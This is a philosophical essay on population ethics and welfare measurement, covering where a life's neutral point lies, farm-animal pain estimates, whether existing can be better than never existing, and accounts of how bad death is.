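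The question was also about whether the world should exist, which concerns impersonal value. People in the second of these experiments had accepted that an even mixture would be neutral from the point of view of those living it. Caviola and colleagues point out that people can still ask for more happiness without contradicting themselves. But because they did, the 60% may not be a judgement about when a life is good for the one who lives it.

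Even so, *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies this asymmetry to the life ratings in the *World Happiness Report* and concludes that the world's total is negative. That result depends at least as much on where the neutral point is set as on how much weight is given to ratings below it. The average rating in Grilo's distribution is 5.14. If the neutral point is 5, a weight of 1.2 on the ratings below it makes the total negative. If the neutral point is 2, the weight has to be more than 20. The same would be true of one long life whose years were spread over the scale in this way.

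### Whether people overrate their lives

All of these methods rely on what people report, and David Benatar thinks people are much too positive about their own lives. He argues that we remember good things more easily than bad ones, expect the future to be better than it will be, and get used to misfortunes. He says we also judge our lives by comparing them with other people's, so we overlook the bad things that happen to everyone. Evolution could explain some of this, since people who think life is good are more likely to survive and have children.

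The point about comparison is strong. MacAskill, whom Grilo quotes, also thinks that satisfaction surveys show how people are doing relative to one another but show little about how they are doing in absolute terms. The point about getting used to things is weaker. If a man who has lost a leg enjoys his days as much as he did before, he isn't mistaken about them, because his life has recovered. There is even less room for error if well-being is life satisfaction and each person decides where their own zero is.

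A bias also changes the measured balance only if it shifts the rating and the zero point by different amounts. If someone rates every life one point too high, including the life they consider neutral, the distance between their rating and the zero point stays the same. Memory can't distort reports that people make during an experience, although hope and comparison still can. If the skipping study is roughly right, people's bad experiences would have to be about two-thirds worse than it found for the average balance to fall to zero. Benatar gives good reasons to expect some exaggeration, but they don't establish that it is this large.

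### Grading the lives of farm animals

Animals can't fill in surveys, so people have to judge for them. For much of the twentieth century, animal welfare scientists looked mainly for suffering. Sebo, in *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, describes a shift towards counting good states as well, which T. J. Kasperbauer and Peter Sandøe welcome.

In 2009 the Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the British government, proposed three grades for the quality of a farm animal's life: a life not worth living, a life worth living and a good life. It wanted the grade to reflect the animal's own point of view over its whole life, including transport and slaughter. The Council said that every farm animal should have at least a life worth living, and that a growing number should have a good life. The boundary between the lower two grades is the neutral point, and the boundary between the upper two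 marks a life clearly better than neutral.

The grades don't come with a way of adding up experiences, so scientists have instead assessed whether animals have what they need. In 2013, Joanne Edgar and colleagues drew up three levels of provision for laying hens, based on published evidence and expert opinion. Each level gives hens more opportunities for things like comfort, pleasure and interest than British law requires. The levels are practical because an inspector can check whether hens have litter to bathe in but not how much they enjoy it. But they measure how far a farm is above the legal minimum, and a hen kept at that minimum might have a life well below zero.

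Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan argued in 2005 that many farm animals probably have lives not worth living. They judged this from evidence about how farmers keep animals, since nobody had measured the balance of good and bad in those lives. They were responding to the "logic of the larder", the claim that we do animals a favour by buying meat, eggs and milk because the animals wouldn't otherwise exist. They added that some of the other farm animals prevent many wild animals from existing, but that concerns how many animals there are, not how good any one animal's life is for it.

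Later writers have mostly agreed that animals in the worst farming systems have bad lives. Browning and Veit (2020), in *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?*, give the examples of chickens that grow so fast that their legs hurt and sows in crates too narrow to turn around in. They doubt that enjoying food and company makes up for such conditions on the worst farms. They attribute these bad lives to the animals' surroundings, since the same animals can do well in sanctuaries.

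Others disagree about particular species. In 2011 the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk gave caged hens a strongly negative score, chickens raised for meat a score slightly above zero, and beef cattle a score well above zero. On their view, beef cattle are among the farm animals most likely to have good lives.

### Adding up time in pain

The Welfare Footprint Project, led by Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso, estimates the hours animals spend in pain instead of giving an overall verdict on their lives. For each problem, such as lameness, the researchers estimate how many animals have it, how long it lasts and how much of that time they spend in each of four grades of pain. Annoying pain is easy to ignore much of the time. Hurtful pain interferes with what the animal is doing, disabling pain stops it from enjoying anything, and excruciating pain is unbearable even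 for a short time.

A 2022 study compared fast-growing meat chickens with a slower-growing breed. It estimated that a slower-growing bird spends 33 fewer hours in disabling pain (about 66% less), 79 fewer hours in hurtful pain (about 24% less) and 25 fewer seconds in excruciating pain (about 78% less). These figures imply that a fast-growing bird spends about 50 hours in disabling pain, 330 hours in hurtful pain and half a minute in excruciating pain.

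The figures give hours of pain at each grade, and the researchers leave open how to weight the grades. The figures also exclude pleasure, so estimating a balance from them requires further assumptions. Suppose the bird lives for six weeks and is awake for 16 hours a day, or about 670 hours. If none of the pains overlap, it has about 290 waking hours without pain, and we can generously count each of them as 1 unit of good.

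| Badness of a hurtful hour | Badness of a disabling hour | Balance of the life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 290 − 165 − 100 = +25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 290 − 165 − 250 = −125 |
| 1 | 10 | 290 − 330 − 500 = −540 |

The life is good only on the mildest of these weights. Those seem too mild, because they imply that two pleasant hours would make up for an hour of pain so bad that the bird could enjoy nothing else. So Matheny and Chan's judgement looks right for these birds, though it depends on weights that nobody has measured. On the view that nothing can make up for extreme suffering, the half-minute of excruciating pain would make the life bad overall, whatever the weights. But that figure is an average over many birds, and most may have no such pain while a few have a lot of it.

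We can be more confident that the slower-growing breed has the better life. On the central estimates, it has less of all three kinds of pain even though it lives about two weeks longer, so it does better however we weight them. The estimate for hurtful pain is the least certain, ranging from 260 fewer hours to 99 more, partly because a longer life leaves more time for it.

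## Comparing a life with never existing

People who defend beef farming by pointing out that the steers wouldn't otherwise exist usually mean that the steers gained by being born, not just that they have good lives. The English reformer Henry Salt thought this comparison was a fallacy. On the comparative view, a life is good for someone if and only if it is better for them than never existing. Arrhenius (2015), in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, thinks this is the most attractive definition of a good life for anyone who accepts that the comparison makes sense. The steer's +15 would then measure how much better its two years were for it than never existing.

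Pummer, in *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, describes a simple argument. People with good lives have reason to be glad that they exist, and the best explanation seems to be that existing is better for them than never existing. Ralf Bader suspects that such people are glad to still be alive rather than glad to exist at all, which only requires comparing a longer life with a shorter one. Or they may be glad about something other than their well-being. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, imagine a man whose life has been mostly struggle and suffering, but who has treated others well and met his troubles with courage. He might be glad to have lived, and insulted if a neighbour told him that his life wasn't worth living, even though he knows that it has gone badly for him.

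### Broome's argument

Broome argues that living can't be better for anyone than never having lived. Applied to a woman with a good life, his argument goes like this:

1. Suppose it is better for her to live than never to have lived.
2. Then never living is worse for her than living.
3. So if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her.
4. But if she had never lived, there would have been no her for it to be worse for.
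5. So it is not better for her to live than never to have lived.

If a happy life is better for someone than never existing, it seems to follow that never existing is worse for them, because "worse" is the reverse of "better" just as "shorter" is the reverse of "taller". Jesper Ryberg rejects this inference, holding that a happy life can be better for someone than never existing although never existing is not worse. Bykvist (2007), in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, calls this a desperate move. It is more doubtful that, if never existing is worse for a woman who exists, it would also have been worse for her had she never existed.

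The argument applies equally to bad lives. If it works, a child whose life is nothing but agony is no worse off than if its parents had never conceived it.

The view that nobody can be better or worse off than if they had never existed is especially awkward for people who think that nothing can make the world better without being better for some particular person. Suppose we must choose between a future in which a million people have wonderful lives and one in which a different million have hellish lives, and the choice doesn't affect anyone alive now. Together, these views imply that neither future is better for anyone, so neither is better. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, think this is plainly wrong. Broome can avoid this conclusion because he thinks that a good life can make the world better without being better for the person who lives it.

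### Zero well-being for those who never exist

One reply to Broome is that people who never exist have a well-being level of zero. Melinda Roberts writes about Nora, whose life is worse than nothing. In a world without Nora, she has no properties, and Roberts thinks an empty set of properties adds up to zero well-being, which is better than Nora's actual negative level. Matthew Adler tentatively agrees. Nils Holtug argues for the view by comparing Nora's non-existence with a life in which nothing good or bad ever happens. Such a life has zero value for the person living it. Nothing good or bad happens to people who never exist either, so their non-existence should have zero value for them too.

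Broome objects that having no value is different from having a value of zero. Logic has no temperature, but that doesn't mean it is at zero degrees and therefore colder than the ocean. Holtug replies that temperature is a special case, because a thing must have certain properties to have a temperature of zero, whereas it need only lack certain properties to have a value of zero.

Bykvist thinks the main problem is that there is nobody for whom non-existence could be neutral. A steer in a lifelong coma has zero well-being because it exists and nothing is good or bad for it. If there is no steer, there is nothing to have that level of well-being. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz add that Roberts seems to contradict herself by saying that Nora has no properties in a world where Nora never exists, and then giving her the property of having zero well-being there.

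Holtug could say that "neutral for her" just means "neither good nor bad for her", which is true of a woman who doesn't exist. Bykvist shows that this definition has strange results. The number six would be neutral for you, because it can't be good or bad for you. In a world without you, somebody else's toothache would be neutral for you and bad for them, so it would be better for you than for them. Perfect equality would require everyone alive to have a well-being of exactly zero, because otherwise they would be better or worse off than the people who never existed.

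An economist comparing two possible populations can still enter a zero for anyone missing from one of them and get the right totals. But the zero only means that this person adds nothing to the total. It doesn't show that being born was a gain for anyone.

### Better for her because she exists

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree with Broome that if the woman had never lived, nothing would have been worse for her. But they think living can still be better for her than never having lived. On their view, "better for" is a relation between a person and two states of affairs, and it can hold only if all three exist. A state of affairs is abstract and exists even when it isn't the case, much as a plan exists when nobody has carried it out. Since the woman exists too, living can be better for her than never having lived, which is then worse for her. If she had never lived, the relation would not have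 held, because she would not have existed.

A woman can prefer her life to never having lived, even though she would have had no preferences if she had never lived. Bykvist accepts this but thinks benefits are different. He thinks nobody benefits from something unless things would have been worse for them without it.

*Comparing existence and non-existence* (Greaves and Cusbert 2021) objects that the crucial premise of the standard argument against the comparison implies that no world is better than any other for anyone. The premise would have this result if it required whatever is better for someone to be better for them however things turn out. A life without toothache is better for you than the same life with it. But it would not have been better for you if your parents had never met, because you would not have existed, so on this premise it isn't better for you now. Broome could reply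 that a comparison has to hold only in the two worlds it compares, and you exist in both of these. But he would then need to explain why it must hold in those two worlds if it needn't hold in a third.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also have to explain what "better for her" means, since they don't think she would have had a lower level of well-being if she had never lived. They suggest imagining her guardian angel, who cares only about her. Between two outcomes in which she exists, the angel prefers the one in which she is better off. The angel also prefers a good life for her to no life, and no life to a miserable one. On the more ambitious version of this idea, one outcome is better for someone than another if and only if we ought to prefer it for that person's sake.

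This account risks being circular. If preferring something for someone's sake means preferring it because it is better for them, we have explained "better for" in terms of itself. If it means something wider, the account may give wrong answers. We might want a friend, for his own sake, to be the kind of person who grieves over other people's suffering, even though the grief isn't good for him. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz recognise the problem and think that even a circular account can show how "better for" and "for someone's sake" are related.

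Bykvist also thinks we can explain the angel's preferences without the comparison. The angel of someone with a miserable life wants to prevent the misery, which in this case requires that the person never be born. Not being born is then good in the way a vaccine is good, because of what it prevents. But unlike a vaccinated child, who goes on to enjoy good health, a person who is never born does not exist to enjoy the result.

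Another difficulty arises when people use the comparison to decide whether to have a child. Suppose an act is wrong if it is worse for someone and better for nobody, and not wrong if it is worse for nobody. A couple are deciding whether to conceive a child who would be miserable. If they do, there is a child for whom existing is worse than never existing, so they act wrongly. If they don't, there is no such child, so conceiving one wouldn't have been wrong. They can't tell whether the act would be wrong until they know whether they will do it, so the principle can't help them decide.

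Arrhenius and Rabinowicz can answer this by asking whether the act would be worse for somebody who would exist if the couple went ahead. The answer is yes, whatever the couple do. But Bykvist can then ask why the comparison is needed, since the couple already know that the child's life would contain far more bad than good, and this alone seems enough reason not to conceive it. The account of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz survives Broome's argument, but it is less clear that it adds anything to what we know about the child from the balance of good and bad in its life.

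### The son Nelson never had

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that never existing can be better or worse for someone even if that person never exists. They find it odd that never existing should be better for a miserable child while a couple is deciding whether to have it, but no longer better for the child once the couple has decided against it. We can talk sensibly about what would have happened if Pope Francis had married, and they find it no more mysterious to talk about a son whom Admiral Nelson would have had if he had survived Trafalgar. In their view, if the son would have had a great life, it was worse for him not to be born. They agree with Broome that the son has no well-being, but they need only a level of well-being for existing people that is as good as never existing, so that any life above that level is better than none.

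When we imagine the Pope married, we start with a particular man and change something about his life, whereas with Nelson's son we have only a description that applies to nobody. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve require the description to be rich enough to pick out one possible person, but even then nobody has lost anything. One could instead say that merely possible people do exist, although they aren't concrete and never live, so there is someone for things to be worse for. Ingmar Persson holds a view of this kind, which Bykvist and Campbell criticise in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that a merely possible person could have only a merely possible level of well-being.

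Pummer gives an argument that does not rely on our intuitions about unborn sons. Suppose that a developing thing becomes a person once it has enough of some gradual property, such as a mental capacity. In the first case, it has just enough for one second, so a person called Lucy exists for that second before something destroys her. Had she lived, she would have had 80 good years. In the second case, it has very slightly less and is destroyed after the same second, so Lucy never exists. If only the first case is worse for Lucy than living on, then a tiny change in the property makes a difference worth 80 good years, or 1,080 if she would have lived that long. Pummer concludes that never existing, as in the second case, is worse for her too.

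We could also reason in the other direction. Perhaps never existing is no loss to Lucy, and dying after one second is hardly a loss either. Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, notes that many people think it is worse for a twenty-year-old to die than for a human being who has just begun to exist, although the younger one loses more years. Pummer assumes instead that a death gets worse without limit as the good life it prevents gets longer, even if the victim has almost no psychological ties to that future. Someone who rejects this assumption can avoid the sudden jump without accepting that never existing is bad for Lucy.

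If good lives are better for people than never existing, we have to decide how much this should count. Suppose ten people have lives worth 100 each. We could raise them to 101 and create 1,000 more people with lives worth 1. This would be better for the original ten, and better for the newcomers than never existing. We could then give all 1,010 people lives worth 2, raising the total from 2,010 to 2,020 and removing the inequality. If both changes are improvements, 1,010 people at 2 are better than ten at 100. With larger numbers, we reach Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that their view leads to this conclusion if whatever is better for everyone is better overall and a large enough gain in equality is an improvement. They suggest this could be a reason to doubt the comparison, to accept Parfit's conclusion or to be more careful about what is better for everyone.

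Fairness raises a similar problem. If Fiona and Georgina both have an illness and we can treat only one of them, we should arguably give them an equal chance of treatment, even if it would give Fiona a life worth 70 and Georgina one worth 69. But if neither exists yet and we can create only one, it doesn't seem unfair to choose Fiona. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that the good we do by creating someone may not have the same moral force as the good we do for someone who already exists, though they can't explain why.

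### Good without being better

Parfit agreed with Broome that existing can't be better for someone than never existing, but thought that it can still be good for them. Philosophers now call this a non-comparative benefit. Bykvist, who defends the idea, distinguishes a state that is good for you from one that is better for you than an alternative. A state is often both, but it can be one without the other.

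| | In itself | Compared with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery winner who can now lead a rich and fulfilling life | good | better |
| A dying patient whose treatment eases the pain | bad | better |
| A fairly rich man who loses some money | can still be good | worse |
| Someone born to a good life | good | no comparison |
| Someone born to a miserable life | bad | no comparison |

On this view, the parents of a miserable child did something bad for the child by conceiving it, although the child isn't worse off than if it had never existed. It doesn't matter that the child didn't exist when they acted. If someone leaves broken glass in the woods and it cuts a child years later, the act harmed the child even if the child wasn't yet born at the time.

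Bykvist also gives an example unrelated to birth. If I have to cause you severe pain and choose the mildest pain I can, I still harm you, even though you would have been no better off if I had done anything else. This example is weaker than it looks, because you are worse off than you were a minute earlier, which isn't true of a child who has just come into existence. But pain is also bad for someone who has had it since birth, and we can see this without describing an alternative.

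Anna Smajdor denies that anyone can be harmed by being created, however much they suffer. She relies on Immanuel Kant's claim that existence is not a property, so that a hundred real coins contain no more than a hundred possible ones. She argues that bringing something into existence can't harm it if doing so adds no other property to it. Williams and Harris (2014), in *What is the harm in harmful conception*, reply that she has confused comparative with non-comparative harm. Parents who conceive a suffering child bring about actual suffering, which a merely imagined child doesn't feel, even if Kant's point shows that the real child has no more properties than the imagined one.

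Broome thinks that goodness can always be explained in terms of betterness, so he might ask what "good for her" means if it doesn't mean better than something. Brown's definitions already answer this, because they compare a life only with shorter versions of itself.

On the non-comparative view, the steer still had a good life, but this doesn't settle how much the steer's +15 should count against somebody else's loss. Bykvist leaves this open, but suggests that someone who thinks late abortion is morally different from contraception might weigh the benefits of being created differently from the benefits of going on living. Pummer raises a similar question about the Global Burden of Disease study, which health officials use to set priorities. The study counts the years of life that people lose by dying early, and we could ask whether years should also count when they go unlived because nobody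 was born. If being better for someone has special importance, a benefit that is good for someone without being better for them will presumably count for less.

The view also doesn't settle whether a good life is a reason to create the person who would live it. McMahan (2013) imagines a choice between creating a person who will live to 80 and a different person, equally well off while alive, who will live to 60. Neither choice is worse for anybody, but it still seems better to create the person who will live to 80, and the larger non-comparative benefit explains why. But a new person will exist whichever we choose, so the case doesn't show that we have a reason to create one person rather than none.

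According to Jeff McMahan, most people believe that the misery in a possible life is a reason not to start it, but that its happiness is not by itself a reason to start it. Non-comparative benefits don't explain this difference, because a happy life is good for someone in the same sense as a miserable life is bad for them. In *Anti-Natalism and the Asymmetry* (2024), Belshaw tries to explain it by what individuals want. Pain is bad for anyone who feels it, but Belshaw thinks that a painless death is bad only for those who want to go on living and have some idea of a future. If we have no reason to save a newborn's happy life for the newborn's own sake, we have no reason to start that life either. Many people will find it easier to believe that we have a reason to create happy people than that a newborn loses nothing by dying.

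### Absent pain and absent pleasure

David Benatar thinks that existing is always worse for someone than never existing. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but that the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. The table applies this argument to the steer.

| | The steer exists | The steer never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | present: bad | absent: good |
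| Pleasure | present: good | absent: not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing with respect to pain. He thinks the pleasure in a life gives existing no real advantage, because a steer that never exists isn't missing anything, so never existing is better overall. He accepts that, by the same reasoning, even a blissful life containing a single pinprick would be worse than never existing.

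Smuts (2014), in *To Be or Never to Have Been*, replies that this conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant the difference between pain and pleasure. He imagines a life with 30 units of good and 10 of bad, for a net value of +20. If the absence of the bad is worth +10 and the absence of the good is worth 0, never existing is worth +10, so the life is better. For the steer, existing is worth +15 and never existing +5. In general, a life with g units of good and b units of bad is better than never existing when g − b is greater than b, which means it contains more than twice as much good as bad.

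This scoring is generous to Benatar because it counts each pain twice, once against the life and once in favour of never existing. The steer's life is still better than never existing by 15 − 5 = 10 units, the same value it had when we gave pain double weight. On these figures, Benatar's principle makes it harder, but not impossible, for a life to be better than never existing.

Benatar rejects the scoring and offers an analogy with two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick falls ill from time to time but recovers quickly. Healthy cannot recover quickly but never falls ill. The ability is good for Sick, yet its absence is not bad for Healthy, and Sick is no better off than Healthy. Smuts answers that recovering quickly is valuable only because it restores health, which Healthy has all along, whereas pleasure is good in itself and someone who never exists has none.

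Smuts thinks Benatar wrongly assumes that something is a real advantage only if lacking it would be bad. Being able to fly like Superman would be an advantage, but it isn't bad for you that you can't. Likewise, someone with a mild headache who finds a large pile of cash may be better off than someone with neither, but that doesn't make it bad to go without the cash. So never existing could be "not bad" and still be less good than a happy life.

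Benatar also judges absent pain and absent pleasure by different standards. He calls absent pain good by considering the interests of the individual who would have existed, but says of absent pleasure that nobody exists to miss it. If we consider that individual's interests in both cases, absent pleasure is worse for them than present pleasure. If we hold in both cases that nobody exists, absent pain isn't good for anyone either. Swapping the two standards would even imply that a life of torture with one pleasant moment is better than never existing.

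Benatar defends the difference partly on the grounds that it explains, for example, why we should avoid creating miserable people but have no duty to create happy ones. Nebel tries to explain this without implying that a life is worse than never existing if it contains even a pinprick of pain. He thinks that a miserable life is worse for someone than never existing, but that a good life is neither better nor worse than never existing, nor equally good.

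Nebel's explanation begins with conditional desires, such as wanting to scratch your nose if it itches. An itch you can't scratch is worse than no itch, but an itch you can scratch needn't be better than no itch. Nebel suggests that many of the good things in life are like this. Friendship, for example, might be worth wanting for someone only on the condition that she grows up. As far as friendship is concerned, growing up without friends would then be worse for her than never growing up, but growing up with friends would not be better. If we extend this to never existing, a life without such goods can be worse than no life, but a life full of them isn't better.

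Even a very good life may leave some of these desires unfulfilled. If the unfulfilled ones count against starting the life and the fulfilled ones don't count in its favour, we reach Benatar's conclusion that coming into existence is always a harm. Nebel denies that his view has such unacceptable consequences. To avoid them, the good things in a life must be able to make up for its disappointments without giving us a reason to start the life. We often treat promises this way. Keeping most of them can make up for breaking a minor one, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. If the goods in a steer's life worked the same way, a farmer who bred a steer into misery would have made things worse for it, but a farmer who bred a contented one would not have made things better for it.

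## Comparing a life with a longer one

The life of a steer that dies at 2 can be compared with the life of one that dies at 12, but a steer that never exists has no life to compare. This makes it easier to say what an animal lost by dying early than what it gained by being born. On the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in his 1970 essay, death is bad for someone if it deprives them of good things they would otherwise have had, and it can be good for them if the rest of their life would have been bad.

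McMahan, in *Foreword*, the opening of a 2019 collection on the harm of death, calls the numerical version of this idea the life comparative account:

badness of a death = value of the life it prevented − value of the life it ended

For the steer, that is 90 − 15 = 75. The zero cancels out, as we saw, so we can't tell from the account whether the life was good. Suppose a second steer spent two years in a filthy shed, had a life worth −15, and died when a sanctuary was about to take it in. Its remaining years would have been worth +75, bringing its whole life to +60, so it lost 60 − (−15) = 75 by dying. The two steers lost the same amount, although one had a good life and the other a bad one.

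The loss is often just the good the individual would have had in the missing years. Broome points out in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life* that the loss can be larger, because later years can also add value to earlier ones, as when an election win makes a politician's years of struggle worthwhile.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because it isn't present while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes. His modern followers conclude that death can't harm anyone, since there is nobody left to harm and no time at which the harm happens. Defenders of the deprivation account answer that the harm is a difference between two whole lives, which needn't fall at any particular time. Broome compares death to cutting the last chapter from a book, which shortens the book without shortening any of the remaining pages. Skrzypek (2024), in *Epicureanism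 and euthanasia*, imagines two lives that are the same for seventy years. One then ends with a score of 100, while the other continues through two years of suffering and ends with 90. He argues that the shorter life can't be better for the person, because there is no time at which it is better. But this assumes that two totals can differ only if some part they share differs, which is false of the book. Skrzypek also accepts that if death can't harm us, it can't benefit us either, so ending the life of a dying patient in agony does the patient no good.

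Epicurus's Roman follower Lucretius argued that since we don't mind having missed the ages before our birth, we shouldn't mind missing those after our death. This is a problem for the life comparative account. If a woman who died at 70 could have been born ten years earlier and still died on the same day, the account implies that her late birth was as bad for her as dying ten years too soon would have been. Perhaps it was, and we mind it less only because we care more about future good things than past ones.

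### Which longer life

The longer life in the comparison never happened, so we have to decide what it would have been like. Nagel wrote that we can imagine anyone living on indefinitely, which suggests that every death takes away an unlimited amount of good. McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life*, replies that we can just as easily imagine a future full of misery. We should use the life the person would in fact have had, and a very old man who survives one heart attack will soon die of something else.

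How much a victim lost by dying is hard to settle when something else was about to kill them anyway. In one of McMahan's cases, a bus kills two men of about 30, Joe and Schmoe. An autopsy shows that a disease would have killed Joe within two months, so he seems to have lost two months, while Schmoe lost decades. In another case, a soldier, Ivan, shoots a young cavalry officer in the charge of the Light Brigade. If Ivan had missed, Boris would have shot the officer a few seconds later. By the same reasoning, the officer lost only a few seconds, which is absurd.

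McMahan's solution is to imagine that the whole chain of causes leading to the death had not occurred. Without the chain that led to Ivan's shot, there would have been no Crimean War and no Boris, so the officer would probably have had a long life. Without the chain that put Joe in front of the bus, Joe would still have had the disease. McMahan doesn't think Joe's mother is wrong to grieve for a young man who lost his whole future, but he thinks the bus and the disease together took that future away, not the bus alone.

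On this method, it matters a great deal why Boris was aiming at the officer. If Boris were a jealous rival who had nothing to do with the war, he wouldn't be part of the chain that led to Ivan's shot, and Ivan's bullet would have deprived the officer of only seconds of life. Yet the officer's death would seem no less tragic. McMahan could say that Ivan and Boris together deprived the officer of his future, as the bus and the disease together deprived Joe of his. But that explanation would work just as well for the original case, so McMahan wouldn't need to imagine what would have happened without the war.

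Ben Bradley instead accepts that how bad a death is depends on the comparison we have in mind, which varies with the context. McMahan agrees that we need such judgements to make decisions. Doctors who can prevent a haemorrhage in a man dying of cancer should ask what his next few days would be like, not what his life would have been like without cancer. But McMahan also wants a single overall verdict, so that we know how much to pity someone who has died. Broome thinks that decisions don't require such a verdict, because we can compare the lives that would result from each option.

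For farm animals, the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The figure of 75 assumes that the farmer would otherwise have let the steer live to 12. If he would otherwise have killed it a week later, it lost about 0.14 units. Imagining away all the causes of its death may not help, because they arguably include the farmer's decision to raise cattle for beef, without which the steer wouldn't have existed. McMahan faces a similar problem with a woman who dies of a genetic condition, because anyone born without the condition would have been a different person. One of his suggestions is to keep the condition and imagine away only its effects. Likewise, we can imagine that the farmer bred the steer for beef and then spared it. Since he could have done so, this is the right comparison for judging what he did to it. A lorry driver who only chose which steers to take on Monday and which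 to take a week later made a difference of about 0.14 units to each steer taken on Monday.

### What the victim had already had

Bradley (2007), in *How Bad Is Death?*, notes that on the deprivation account the badness of a death needn't depend on how good the life was before it. Suppose two women die at 40, and each would have had forty more years at 10 units a year. One had a wonderful life and the other a wretched one, but their deaths are equally bad because each woman loses 400 units. Yet people often think a death is less tragic if the person had already lived well or achieved great things.

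McMahan answers by separating how bad a death is from how fortunate the person was overall. He imagines two old men, Faust and Fred, who have had equally good lives. Faust drinks an elixir that gives him the body of an eighteen-year-old, and the next day a bus kills them both. Faust's death is worse, because he lost a second youth and Fred lost only a few years. But Faust was no less fortunate overall, since both men got the same amount out of life. Similarly, we may pity the wretched woman more because her life was worse, though her death was no worse. On this view, the +15 the steer had already enjoyed doesn't reduce its loss of 75.

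### The earliest death

The steer would have lost 90 units if it had died at birth, and 7.5 if it had died at 11. If a good human life is worth 1 unit a year for 80 years, a newborn who dies loses 80 units and a twenty-year-old who dies loses 60. If we begin to exist at conception, an embryo's death is the worst.

McMahan finds this hard to believe. He estimates that two out of three human embryos die before birth. If each of those deaths were worse than the death of an adult, we would be living through a continuing catastrophe and would surely do more about it. Millum (2015), in *Age and Death*, reports that the United States had 1,118,000 miscarriages and stillbirths in 2008 and about 2.5 million other deaths. Yet only a small part of the roughly $31 billion a year that the National Institutes of Health received went to research on preventing miscarriage.

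McMahan also argued that, on the life comparative account, it would be extremely important to prevent the conception of anyone who would die within seconds. Bradley answered that preventing the conception wouldn't give the embryo any of the life it would lose. If a doctor cures you of a fatal disease, and ten years later you die of something else that deprives you of another ten years, the doctor hasn't deprived you of anything, even though you couldn't have suffered the later loss without the cure. Millum accepts this reply, so he relies on the miscarriages that research might prevent, since those embryos could then live the lives they would otherwise lose.

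Bradley also suggested that the harm to an embryo might be huge but matter little morally, because embryos have little moral status. Millum replies that we usually decide how much a harm matters by asking how bad it is for the victim. People who are troubled by early miscarriages only for the parents' sake seem to think the embryo has suffered little harm, not that they are ignoring an immense one.

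How much a country spends on research is weak evidence of what its people believe. They may doubt that the research would succeed, or they may not think an embryo is already one of us. Someone who thinks we begin to exist when we become conscious can also say that an embryo loses nothing. But the life comparative account still implies that it is worse for a newborn to die than for a twenty-year-old, and many people who have no view about embryos reject that. The Global Burden of Disease study once used weights that made an adolescent's death worse than a newborn's, and later dropped them. As McMahan points out, the study then counted a death just after birth as the greatest loss and a death just before birth as no loss.

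### Ties to one's own future

McMahan's alternative is the time-relative interest account, on which the badness of a death depends on the loss and on how strongly the victim is tied to the future they lost. These ties are psychological. A woman is tied to herself next year because she will remember today, carry out plans she is making now and keep most of her beliefs and character. A newborn has hardly any such ties to the adult it would become. In a passage that Millum quotes, McMahan writes that its future "might just as well have belonged to someone else". Ehlert (2024), in *Severity and death*, writes the account as a multiplication:

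badness of a death = good lost × strength of the ties

If the strength of the steer's ties to its future is 0.2, its death has a badness of 75 × 0.2 = 15. Nobody has measured this strength, and using one number is a simplification, since McMahan thinks an animal has stronger ties to next month than to the distant future. If the strength were 0.5 for the first lost year and halved every year after that, the badness would be about 7.5. The value of the steer's life is also 15, but the figures match only because we chose 0.2. The badness measures how much the steer had at stake when it died, not the value of its whole life.

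The next table applies the account to humans. Millum uses 0.25 for a newborn as an arbitrary example. The full strength at age 5 follows his proposal in *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death*.

| Age at death | Good lost | Strength of ties | Badness of the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 5 | 75 | 1 | 75 |
| 20 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 70 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Millum uses "gradualism" for any view on which death gets worse as a child develops and later becomes less bad as there is less life left to lose. Gradualists don't have to accept McMahan's theory of ties. Peter Singer thinks that killing a person is normally worse than killing another kind of being because people have so many preferences about the future, and young children acquire such preferences gradually. Bradley himself has since developed a gradualist view, on which the badness of a death depends on how far the victim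 is a subject of well-being.

No theory gives precise strengths. Children recognise themselves in a mirror at about 18 months but don't grasp that they persist through time until they are 3 or older, and nobody has said how much each ability counts. Millum suggests that the strength starts to build at 28 weeks of pregnancy, when a foetus can probably feel pain, is close to full by the age of two and is full by five. McMahan thinks that death may be worst in adolescence or later, partly because older people have invested more in their futures. Millum answers that someone who loses money on the stock market is no worse off than someone who never had any to invest. He also warns academics against assuming that death is especially bad for people with long-term projects like writing books, because he thinks an unemployed couch potato has about as much to lose as an intellectual.

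### Objections to time-relative interests

Broome argues that the account is incoherent. Suppose a doctor can treat only one of two patients, a newborn and a twenty-year-old, who both have a disease that will kill them in thirty years but would otherwise live to 80. The newborn would lose 50 good years and the adult 30. If we use the ties they have to their futures today, the newborn's loss counts as 50 × 0.25 = 12.5, so the doctor should treat the adult. In thirty years, both patients will have full ties and their losses will count as 50 and 30, so the doctor should wish she had treated the newborn. Millum replies that we should always use the ties people will have when they die, so the doctor should treat the newborn. This is a good answer because the disease does no harm until it kills.

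Another difficulty concerns a one-day-old baby who will die now unless a doctor treats it, and will die of the same condition at 35 if she does. Dying now would deprive it of 35 years, which count as 35 × 0.25 = 8.75. Dying at 35 would deprive it of 45 years, which count in full. The later death is therefore worse, but we should obviously save the baby. McMahan accepts both claims, since 35 good years are better for the baby than one day. A life that ends in a worse death can still be better for someone, because the badness of a death is relative to the person's situation when they die and the value of a life isn't.

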